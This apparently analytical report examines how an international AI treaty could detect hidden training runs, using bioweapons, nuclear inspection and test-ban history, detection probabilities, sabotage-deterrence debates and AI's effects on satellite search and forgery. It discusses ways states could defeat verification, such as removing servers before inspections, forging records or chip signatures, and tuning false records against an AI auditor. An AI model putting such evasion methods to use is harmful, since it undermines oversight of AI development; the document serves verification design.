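The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and at about the same time decided to use genetic engineering to make more effective germ weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. These other institutes and factories worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat.

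No inspector had a right to visit the laboratories. Britain had proposed a treaty with verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed the verification provisions from the final text. The laboratories also had an innocent explanation, because much of the equipment used to make weapons is also used to make vaccines.

Biopreparat gave its staff different explanations according to their clearance. It told those with the lowest clearance that their institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15 percent of the work. It told those with more access that they were developing defences against germ attack. Only a small group officially knew about the weapons. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, 30 people had clearance for the weapons work. Others must have guessed, and one senior scientist later mocked the idea that anybody could have failed to guess.

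Other governments had seen signs of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States protested repeatedly but could not prove otherwise. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while visiting France. He revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and gave more detail.

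Even a director at Biopreparat could not reveal everything about the Soviet biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that Biopreparat's managers did not have the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. The government's documents remain secret, so outsiders know far more about the laboratories than about how the army meant to use the weapons.

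Pasechnik's evidence also did not stop the work at once. Britain and the United States raised it privately in May 1990, partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and Soviet officials denied it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme and ordered it to end. Foreign inspectors never gained access to the main military laboratories. Zilinskas reports that Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the programme was offensive.

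This case is closer to AI than Iraq's, because the equipment was ordinary and much of the value was in knowledge. An AI company could likewise give most of its engineers lawful work while a small group trained a forbidden model. But if the group used the same data centre as the other engineers, its operators might notice that a large share of the chips was running work that nobody had explained to them.

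### What informants and inspectors contributed

Insiders were important in most of these discoveries, but they rarely came forward early. Iraq's programme gives a rough idea of how rarely. If its workforce averaged half of the final 27,000 over nine years, its members worked about 120,000 person-years before the war, and none of them is publicly known to have revealed the electromagnetic plant in that time. That is consistent with each worker having at most about a 1 in 40,000 chance per year of revealing it. At that rate, an AI project with 500 staff would have at most a 6 percent chance of a similar disclosure in five years.

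The estimate assumes that people act independently, and many of the Iraqi workers may not have known what they were building. They also lived under a dictatorship that might have killed their families for talking. AI researchers often have colleagues abroad and could carry convincing evidence on a memory stick. Loyalty can also collapse quickly. At least three Iraqi officials with detailed knowledge of the programme defected in the seven months after the war.

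Informants can also be wrong. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, left the country in 1994 and told Western agencies that Iraq's weapons programmes were still active. In 2002 the White House cited Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes as evidence that it was building centrifuges. American intelligence, which had missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, helped to make the case for war. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no active nuclear weapons programme and concluded that the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets.

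*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that no state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under the standard inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities elsewhere without the IAEA noticing. The inspections probably deterred cheating at declared sites and led governments to cheat at undeclared ones instead.

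*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* notes that Iraq carried out some of its secret work in buildings next to ones that the IAEA was inspecting. The inspectors' job was to check declared nuclear material. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no government had given it evidence to justify one in Iraq. Its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Baker concludes that tips from those agencies now appear irreplaceable for finding secret sites.

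### The Additional Protocol

The failure in Iraq led to a roughly five-year reappraisal of nuclear inspections, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*. The IAEA already had the legal power to make some improvements, such as using satellite images, demanding building designs earlier and taking environmental samples. (Inspectors often take these samples by wiping a surface with a cloth, which can pick up microscopic particles of uranium.) The other improvements required new legal authority, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol.

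States that accept the Additional Protocol must report on all parts of their nuclear industry, from mines to waste, including research and centrifuge manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit the sites involved, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere in the country, but a government that cannot provide access may offer an alternative. As of March 2023 the protocol was in force in 141 states, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*.

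The protocol's record is good but short. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while the protocol applied to it. In Iran, samples from three suspected sites contained uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. But Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2006, around the time it began building Fordow, and stopped again in 2021. Each state chooses whether to accept the protocol, so the states with something to hide are the most likely to refuse. Its checks can also take a long time. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement.

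Baker traces the original gap to several assumptions made by the negotiators around 1970. They apparently expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites, and thought that few countries could build a complete nuclear industry alone. An AI agreement should include powers to search for undeclared sites from the beginning, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does, because a forbidden training run could be over long before governments finished a six-year negotiation on an amendment.

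### How far the comparison holds for AI

The table is biased because it can include only programmes that have come to light. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and announced them only in 1993, after taking them apart. Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes are missing from the record. Governments usually want others to know about their bombs, because bombs deter attack and bring prestige, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a government could use a secret model to design weapons or break into computers without revealing it, and announcing it would invite sanctions.

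AI projects also need less time. Leaving out India's tests, the projects in the table stayed hidden from the public for a combined 40 years, or about one exposure for every eight years of secret work. If that rate were constant, a one-year project would have about a 12 percent chance of exposure, and a one-month project about a 1 percent chance. A hidden project could break the draft treaty's training limit in either period if it had enough chips. The true chances might be higher under a treaty with strict chip controls, or lower because the table omits projects that were never exposed. Either way, a verifier that waited for a defector would usually be too late, unless the state spent years assembling the chips and staff.

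The physical evidence also differs. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years after a government has emptied a building. Chips emit no radiation, and once the racks are gone, the room may look like any other with a large electricity supply. Inspectors would therefore need to arrive while the equipment was still there, as they did at Fallujah. A running AI site may, however, be easier to notice than some nuclear ones. Davis and Kay point out that even 1,000 centrifuges, enough to make material for several bombs a year, are fairly easy to conceal.

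A state needs years to replace a destroyed nuclear plant, but destroying a data centre does not remove a model that somebody has already copied to another country. Copying can also help the verifier, since an engineer could smuggle out training records or code much more easily than an Iraqi worker could have smuggled out part of a 50-ton magnet.

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI rules would be no worse than those that governments managed in nuclear arms control. The argument concerns training on thousands of specialised chips with built-in verification mechanisms, so it applies quite well to the higher compute thresholds, where a hidden project would need tens of thousands of chips and many people to run them. It is much weaker for a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which a few loyal engineers could break.

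## Combining weak evidence into a finding

Most analysts will have weaker evidence than the photographs Israel had from inside the building at al-Kibar. They will have signs such as a list of slightly odd-looking sites, a rumour about missing engineers and a gap in the chip records. None of these signs is enough for an accusation on its own, but together they might be, depending on how often each appears at innocent sites and whether a single deception could explain several of them.

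### How much a flagged site proves

Suppose an analyst lists 1,000 buildings that could hold a hidden data centre, and exactly one does. A test has a 90 percent chance of flagging the real site and a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the other buildings. On average, it will produce 0.9 correct flags and about ten false alarms, so the chance that any one flagged building is the real site is 0.9 ÷ 10.9, or about 8 percent.

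If the analyst applies a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's, only 0.1 false alarms remain on average. Both tests flag the real site 81 percent of the time, so a building flagged by both is the real site with a probability of 0.81 ÷ 0.91, or about 89 percent. But requiring two flags means the analyst misses the real site 19 percent of the time instead of 10.

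| Situation | Chance that a building is the real site after one flag | After two flags |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden site exists, and the tests are independent | 8% | 89% |
| As above, but there is only a 10% chance that any hidden site exists | 0.9% | 45% |
| One hidden site exists, but the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms | 8% | 14% |

The bottom row is the easiest to overlook. If the first test looks for large cooling units and the second measures heat from the roof, a cold-storage warehouse may cause a false alarm in both for the same reason. The 1 percent false-alarm rate is an assumption, since Koopmanschap and Barten give no such rate for the satellite-image classifier they describe.

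The value of a clue depends on how much more often it appears at hidden sites than at innocent ones. That ratio is 90 to 1 for the test in the example. It is close to 1 to 1 for the cranes and guards at the suspected command centre near Beijing, so a dozen clues of that kind would barely change the estimate.

### When one deception defeats every method

Independence matters just as much for the chance of finding a site. Suppose a verifier has five methods, each with a 30 percent chance of detecting a hidden project within a year. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or 17 percent, so the chance that at least one detects it is 83 percent. But if the state uses a single deception that has a 70 percent chance of fooling all five methods and otherwise fools none of them, the five together have only a 30 percent chance of detecting the project, the same as each method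 alone.

Real cases will fall in between. If there is a 40 percent chance that the state can fool all five methods, and otherwise each method independently has a 50 percent chance of detecting the program, the chance that at least one detects it is 58 percent.

A single government can falsify customs files, building permits and electricity records, so they are not three independent sources. Similarly, putting a data centre deep underground hides it from both ordinary photography and most thermal imaging. Neither deception would affect a chip count at a foreign factory or the testimony of an engineer who defects. If a verifier already has five methods of the same kind, adding a different kind would therefore help more than adding a sixth.

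The shared weakness can also be an assumption the analysts share, as when most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges. More photographs of Tarmiya would not have corrected that expectation, but a second team working without knowledge of the first team's conclusions might have.

### Challenge inspections

An inspector inside the building can settle a question that remote tests leave open. The rules on access determine whether the inspector arrives before any evidence is removed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has some of the most detailed access rules.

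Any member of that convention may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The draft AI treaty is weaker because its council would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself unless the final text made an exception. In 1961, Soviet negotiators insisted on a similar veto over nuclear test inspections, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a history of the talks.

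Some treaties cap the number of inspections, which limits harassment and spying but forces the verifier to choose which sites to inspect. If the list of flagged buildings contains the real site and ten innocent ones, three inspections have a 27 percent chance of including the real one, and seven have a 64 percent chance. A second test that shortened the list could help more than several extra inspections.

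The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land in the country. The host then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, which makes five days in all. A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s could start a run of 10^24 FLOP when the notice arrived and finish it two days before inspectors got in. An AI agreement with a low compute threshold would need to give inspectors access within hours.

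Five days is also long enough to remove most of the evidence. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, which weigh roughly 130 kilograms each and 160 tonnes in total. A large crew could load them onto a dozen heavy lorries. A hundred chips would fit in one lorry, and the finished model would fit on a pocket-sized drive. The substation and cooling plant would remain, but they would show only that the building could have held a data centre.

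The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this by requiring the host to record vehicles leaving the site from 12 hours after the inspectors land. A verifier could do better by starting to watch the exits from above before giving notice. A convoy leaving on the night of the notice would itself be strong evidence, as it was in Iraq.

A right to inspect does little good if governments are reluctant to use it. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member demanded a challenge inspection. An accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, risks embarrassment if the site turns out to be legitimate, and may face a retaliatory demand.

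### Three inspections or seven

While negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over how many inspections would be enough. Their instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the sites of unexplained tremors.

*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) reproduces a letter in which Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained that the Americans had at first asked for one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such events a year on their territory, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, so American negotiators wanted up to 20. Better instruments later let Dean suggest eight to ten.

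Moscow's number did not follow such a formula. Moscow offered three inspections in 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to a TIME chronology. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made a new offer of two or three, believing that he was accepting an American proposal. Soviet officials had come away from talks with Dean thinking he would settle for two to four, but Dean denied it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records a Soviet official's complaint that his leaders felt "hoodwinked" when President Kennedy rejected the offer.

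The two sides also disagreed about what an inspection was. Dean wanted "obligatory" visits that Moscow could not refuse, and suspected that the Soviet offer covered only "invitational" ones. He also argued that a quota of two or three was in practice a quota of one, because a government would never use its last inspection early and have none left for the rest of the year.

Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, tried to answer the objection that inspectors might spy. They would accept any reasonable security measures on the journey, provided they could confirm that they had reached the right place and could search it freely. But he would not confine them to earthquake zones, because an unexplained tremor where earthquakes were rare would be especially suspicious. A signal is stronger evidence when it has fewer innocent explanations, so the same tremor would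 count for more there than in an earthquake zone.

By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections, but the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records that William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, privately told the director of the CIA that six would be acceptable. Foster expected 40 or 50 suspicious events a year and thought that intelligence might explain half of them. His staff believed that the Soviet Union could hide one small test or perhaps a few, but not a meaningful series.

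A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that 22 events remain unexplained, that six of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random and always recognise a test when they visit. Three inspections would have a 64 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 93 percent chance. If only one event were a test, the chances would be 14 and 32 percent. The extra four inspections were therefore worth having, but even seven inspections would not reliably catch a single test, and three would often catch at least one test in a series.

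In April, Washington and London reportedly proposed 30 inspections over seven years, just over four a year, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from the time archived by Papers Past. In July, Khrushchev refused to allow any. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where neither side needed inspectors. It did not ban underground tests, which became "a routine event", in the words of the National Security Archive, an American research group.

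In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) draws a lesson for AI from this episode. Each government could use seismology to estimate how much uncertainty would remain, but not to decide how much to accept, so three and seven were both political judgements. Daley expects the same dispute over compute thresholds, with opponents of an agreement treating every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify compliance. He also describes a feedback loop in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions leave more uncertainty, and the other side demands more access.

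The 1963 calculation is less reassuring for AI, because a hidden project may need only one successful training run. Foster's staff could tolerate missing a test because one explosion would not have given the Soviet Union a new weapon. An AI verifier can tolerate missing a violation only if the threshold is low enough that a single violation would leave the state well short of a dangerous system.

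### When the risk of discovery deters cheating

A verifier doesn't have to catch every violation if the risk of being caught discourages states from trying. A government that weighs costs and benefits should find cheating unattractive when:

chance of discovery × cost of discovery > expected gain from cheating

This version assumes that the state keeps its gains even if it is caught. If it would be caught early enough to stop the project, the state gains only when it avoids detection, so the right-hand side shrinks to the gain multiplied by the chance of avoiding detection.

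| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if discovery comes too late | Penalty needed if discovery stops the project |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 times the gain | 2.3 times the gain |
| 83% | 1.2 times the gain | 0.2 times the gain |

With five independent methods and early warning, fairly mild sanctions might be enough. With the same methods but late warning, the penalty has to be six times as large. Daley writes that a monitoring regime provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model.

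Early warning is hard when the training run is short. If a verifier has an 83 percent chance of discovering a project within a year, and the risk of discovery is the same every month, its chance in any one month is only about 14 percent. After discovering the project, it still has to confirm the finding, persuade allies and act. There may be time for all this if the run takes 80,000 H100s a year, but if it takes days, the verifier would have to discover the project while the state was still collecting chips or fitting out the building.

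The condition also fails if nobody will act on a finding. If governments would impose the penalty only half the time, it has to be twice as large to have the same effect. Even strong evidence may not lead governments to act, as the muted first response to the Soviet germ weapons programme showed. Daley recommends that parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond, starting with closer inspection or suspended market access. That would make it harder to ignore a breach, though governments could still dispute whether the evidence met the standard.

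The hardest state to deter is one that expects AI to give it decisive power over its rivals. Trade sanctions look small beside permanent military dominance, and a state that achieved dominance could ignore them anyway. But the gain a state expects depends on its chance of success. A government that thinks its few thousand hidden chips have a 1 percent chance of producing a system that powerful has much less reason to take the risk than one that thinks success is likely. Leaders who fear losing control of the system should also value it less.

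Fear of a rival can push the expected gain from cheating back up. A government that suspects its rival of cheating may see its own secret project as protection against domination, so an agreement also has to give honest states good evidence that others are complying.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a harsher penalty in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if those failed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to race. Unlike nuclear retaliation, the threat works only if rivals can detect the project before it succeeds.

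The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can reliably track each other's progress in AI (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed comparatively little of either. He adds that the work is spread over many laboratories and that a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it. Spying could also provoke a crisis, he warns, particularly if the spies stole research.

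Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing. A government that struck every building flagged by the single test described earlier would hit about eleven innocent buildings for each covert site. The same error rate is tolerable for inspections, which would disrupt an innocent owner's work for a few days.

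In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the AI race rather than their deterrence proposal. They say that states would spy on and threaten each other's projects anyway, and that agreed escalation steps, inspections and regular talks would make mistakes less likely. They expect the dangerous stage, in which AI systems do AI research without human help, to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They point out that the data centres involved are too large and hot to hide underground easily.

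MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a government can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it would need those inspections to see. A rival could also advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, and recommends drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, which outsiders can observe more easily.

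Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that concealed or dispersed data centres might escape attack, and that fear of nuclear retaliation might deter the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a precise line is unnecessary. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. They argue that if a state refused all inspection and moved its computers into bunkers, its rivals would have the confirmation they needed.

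That reply is reasonable for an open race between projects with hundreds of thousands of chips. It is much less convincing for a hidden project under a halt, because the project could fit in an ordinary building and there would be no public refusal to interpret. A saboteur also needs to know where the target is, so the threat of sabotage increases the penalty for being found but doesn't make the project easier to find.

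In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated the probability that the whole argument holds, treating the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then act forcefully enough to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. The product is about 25 percent. Even if the two countries reached such a standoff, Delaney thinks its stability would depend on verification, because each would be tempted to move first if it could not tell whether the other was secretly continuing development.

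## Whether better AI helps the hider or the searcher more

Better AI will probably help the searcher more against projects with many thousands of chips, because these leave traces in more images and records than people can review. It will probably help the hider more with small projects, by reducing the number of people and chips they need. Both judgements are tentative, since nobody has published a trial of AI tools for finding a data centre that a state was trying to hide.

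### A model from nuclear proliferation

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that help others find out. The first kind includes 3D printing, simulation software and AI that can stand in for weapons experts. The second includes satellites, sensors and software that looks for suspicious trade. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure the question, not as a forecast.

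Each side has a score. Hiders start at 20 and searchers at 50, because Allison and Herzog think that detection is well ahead today. The hiders' score rises quickly and then levels off at 120, since companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons but physical limits remain:

hiders' score after t years = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the growth rate. The searchers' score rises in occasional steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme. The chance of detecting an attempt depends on the hiders' lead, which is their score minus the searchers':

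chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × lead))

On this curve, the chance of detection falls steeply as hiders gain on searchers, from 98 percent when hiders are ten points behind to 55 percent when the sides are level and 12 percent when hiders are ten points ahead. It never falls below 10 percent.

Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt every 20 years on average, based on giving each of about ten technically capable states a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting one. They also cite two programmes that began and became known between 1991 and 2024. That count gives a similar rate but leaves out any programme that stayed hidden. In some versions of the model, attempts become up to four times as frequent once hiders have a large lead.

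The scenarios combine three speeds of AI progress with two levels of investment in detection. Capabilities double every 36 months ("Limited AI"), 25 months ("Disruptive AI") or 7 months ("Transformative AI"). With ordinary investment, searchers gain five points in year 3 and four in year 7. With a "moonshot", they gain 12 points in year 1 and 10 in each of years 3 and 6, and the detection curve becomes steeper. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme in ten years.

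| AI progress | Ordinary detection, constant rate of attempts | Moonshot, constant rate of attempts | Ordinary detection, attempts increase with the lead | Moonshot, attempts increase with the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The moonshot almost eliminates the risk when AI progress is slow. When progress is fast, it hardly changes the risk unless it also discourages attempts. In the fastest scenario, hiders overtake searchers after about 13 months, and the moonshot delays this by only four months. The risk falls from 76 to 59 percent almost entirely because there are fewer attempts, since the chance of detecting each one is close to the 10 percent minimum with or without the moonshot.

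In the slow scenario, the moonshot keeps searchers ahead for the full ten years, but by the model's equations, hiders overtake them about four months later. With ordinary detection, hiders overtake searchers after a little over six years. Hiders eventually win in every scenario because their score can reach 120, while the searchers' score never exceeds 82. The model can therefore show how long detection might hold under these assumptions, but not who would win in the long run. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their equation gives a reduction of only about 6 percent.

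Researchers also disagree about whether AI capabilities translate so directly into secret weapons. Montgomery argues that states may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programmes, as they have in the past. Allison and Herzog cite this argument but reply that general-purpose AI is easier to adopt because many people already use it at work.

### What carries over to hidden AI projects

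The difference in pace also applies to AI. A hidden project can use a new AI model on the day it becomes available, whereas an international inspectorate has to test it and persuade member governments to allow its use. Allison and Herzog conclude that when the other side is improving quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does. Timing should also matter more than size for chip registers, which work best if governments start them before anyone has begun to hide chips.

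The physical limits on nuclear weapons apply less well to AI. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of uranium or plutonium, however clever its designers are. An AI project also needs physical equipment, but better training methods keep reducing the amount required.

Unlike a nuclear agreement, an AI agreement could slow the technology that is helping the hiders. If a halt froze the hiders' score after one year of the fastest scenario, the chance of detecting an attempt would be about 75 percent and would rise with the next upgrade. If the halt came a year later, the chance would be 10 percent. The exact figures mean little, but they show how much a short delay in halting could matter if AI progress is fast.

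The model also leaves out the timing of detection. It counts an attempt only as detected or undetected, but a verifier has to discover a forbidden training run before the run finishes.

### Satellite images and trade records

AI helps the searcher most where there is too much material for people to examine. A typical satellite image covers 16 by 16 kilometres, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear safeguards, security in information age requires integrated approach*. Covering China once would take about 37,500 of these images, and an analyst who spent an hour on each would need about 20 years of full-time work. Software could repeat the search every time new images arrived.

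Oak Ridge's researchers have built tools that pick out new buildings and sort them by use, such as housing or industry. Clouds cover more than half the globe at any time, and analysts used to discard any image with too much cloud. Their newer software identifies clouds pixel by pixel, so analysts can keep the clear parts.

The main difficulty is a shortage of training examples. People have to label the images, in which a car may be only one or two pixels wide. Few labelled images of secret nuclear sites exist, and there are no public examples of secret AI data centres. Researchers can train the software on ordinary data centres instead, as Clymer did, but it may then miss a disguised one. A state could also use similar software to check its own disguise. Software can't find a difference that the image doesn't contain, so AI will add little to the search for a one-megawatt site that looks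 like a supermarket.

Trade and financial records may be more promising, because several parties record each purchase and a false entry has to match all their records. Allison and Herzog report, without giving a success rate, that intelligence agencies already use software to search trade, financial and shipping data for illicit purchases. AI might also help to judge whether a declaration is plausible. Scientific American describes SciFy, a DARPA programme that uses AI to assess whether rivals' technical claims are feasible. A verifier could use a similar system to check whether a factory could have rejected as many chips as it reported.

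Finding a discrepancy is only the first step, however. In the Megaspeed case, investigators already knew that about 50,000 chips were missing from the sites Nvidia had inspected. They needed to know what was in the other warehouses, and AI could not have determined that. If AI finds a thousand more such discrepancies, the verifier will need many more inspectors or a good way to choose which leads to pursue.

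### Breaking into computers

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives cyber-security as an example of a narrow field where AI models have improved rapidly. A searcher could use this ability to look for cooling orders in a supplier's files or unexplained payments in a ministry's accounts. A hider could use it to read the verifier's list of suspected sites, alter the chip register or steal an advanced model.

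The hider can protect its most important computers with an air gap. The verifier can't isolate itself as easily because it has to exchange data with inspectors, companies and governments. But the project's suppliers and accountants are probably online too. The parties could also protect the register by each keeping a copy, since an altered copy would not match the others. There is too little public evidence to say which side would gain more.

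### Forged evidence and human sources

AI makes false evidence much easier to produce. In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking new submissions because it had received so many AI-written stories, according to *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026). A verifier that pays for tips about secret data centres could likewise receive too many false tips to check, either from people who want the reward or from a government that wants to waste inspectors' time.

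In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, former CIA officer Mulligan (2026) expects AI to help dishonest informants. They could use a language model to invent a plausible career, keep their stories consistent between meetings, and produce photographs and documents that once required an intelligence agency's help. Mulligan also imagines a government that generates ten fake phone calls for every real one of interest to spies. An analyst who picked one of these calls at random would have a 1 in 11 chance of hearing a real one.

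Forgery works best on evidence that is only information. A government could generate a year of fake electricity bills in an afternoon, but it would still have to get rid of the heat from 100 megawatts of computers. As forgery improves, verifiers should rely more on physical measurements and on records they obtained before anyone had a reason to falsify them.

Mulligan argues that human sources will become more valuable, because somebody inside a government can say which calls are real. But AI also makes those sources harder to meet. A security service can use facial recognition to search old recordings for everyone a suspected spy has passed in the street, and small drones could follow known intelligence officers around the clock. Mulligan points out that a service still can't investigate every person who drops a paper cup in case it contains a memory card, though it can investigate every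 cup that a known spy drops.

An engineer at a guarded site would be much easier to watch than a spy in a city. But Mulligan notes that many people who work on AI are uneasy about it, and some care more about the danger to humanity than about which country wins. Staff on a hidden AI project might therefore have a reason to talk that most weapons workers lacked.

### AI inspectors and lie detectors

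The AI Futures Project hopes that two inventions will eventually make hidden projects much easier to find. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, its list of research topics, calls them "AI Silver Bullet" technologies. One is an AI auditor that can inspect confidential material without revealing it, and the other is a reliable lie detector. Neither yet exists in a form that rival governments could trust.

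An AI auditor might read a site's records inside a sealed room, report whether they were consistent with the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Governments might allow it into military sites where they would never allow foreign inspectors. If each inspection produced only a yes or no answer, 1,000 inspections would reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

The idea is similar to CIVET, the system that reports only whether a nuclear warhead has passed a test, but a language model is much harder to check than CIVET's simple hardware. Each government would want to examine the auditor in case the other had trained it to lie or to ignore certain evidence. But a government with its own copy to examine could cheat by adjusting its false records until the copy accepted them. The verifier could make this harder by choosing questions at random and by giving the auditor physical measurements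 to compare with the records.

At least some laboratory evidence supports lie detection. Mulligan cites a 2025 model by Yuan and colleagues that used facial movements, gaze and head position to distinguish liars from truthful people with 98 percent accuracy, but expects it to do worse outside the laboratory.

Even a lie detector that was 98 percent accurate would lead to many false accusations. Suppose a verifier tests 10,000 officials and engineers, and 100 of them lie about a hidden project. The detector would flag 98 liars and 198 honest people, so two-thirds of the people it flagged would be innocent. The total would be more informative than any single result, since a country without a hidden project would produce about 200 flags instead of 296. But comparing totals works only if the verifier knows the error rate precisely. If the detector flagged 3 percent of honest people in practice,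 a country without a hidden project would produce 300 flags.

Lie detectors could also help the hider. A government could test its own staff and remove anyone thinking of revealing the project. Staff who believed a cover story would pass the verifier's test without lying, as some of Biopreparat's might have. It may therefore be better to test the few ministers and generals who would have to know about a secret project, if they agreed. The AI Futures Project favours faster work on lie detectors but wants it done openly, so that no single government can capture the technology.

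### Building verification devices and finding their flaws

Astral Codex Ten estimates that Plan A's equipment for monitoring data centres is one to two years from being ready. AI could shorten the design work and find flaws before installation, but the parties would still have to manufacture, test and agree to use the devices. Allison and Herzog warn that useful new tools can go unused for years while governments argue about sovereignty, trade secrets and testing.

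A hider does not face these delays. It can examine an installed device with each new AI model, and it may need to find only one flaw. This gives it an advantage when the device is difficult to replace.

AI has already found flaws in systems that people had trusted for years. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advising people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see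 no immediate threat but that researchers expect attacks to improve.

The companies did not discuss what this means for AI verification, so the implications here are inferred. RSA and elliptic curves are widely used for digital signatures, including those a chip can use to sign statements about its location or activity. If an attacker could calculate the secret signing key from the public one, a decoy could forge the chip's statements without anyone opening the chip, and tamper-proof storage for the key would not prevent this.

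Hashes are probably safer, because they rely on different mathematics and nothing in the announcement suggests that they are affected. Anthropic and OpenAI say the findings do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. One of those standards builds its signatures entirely from hash functions, so a serious weakness in those functions would presumably have affected it. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose should therefore still work, unless they rely on an older signature method to show that a hash came from the right device.

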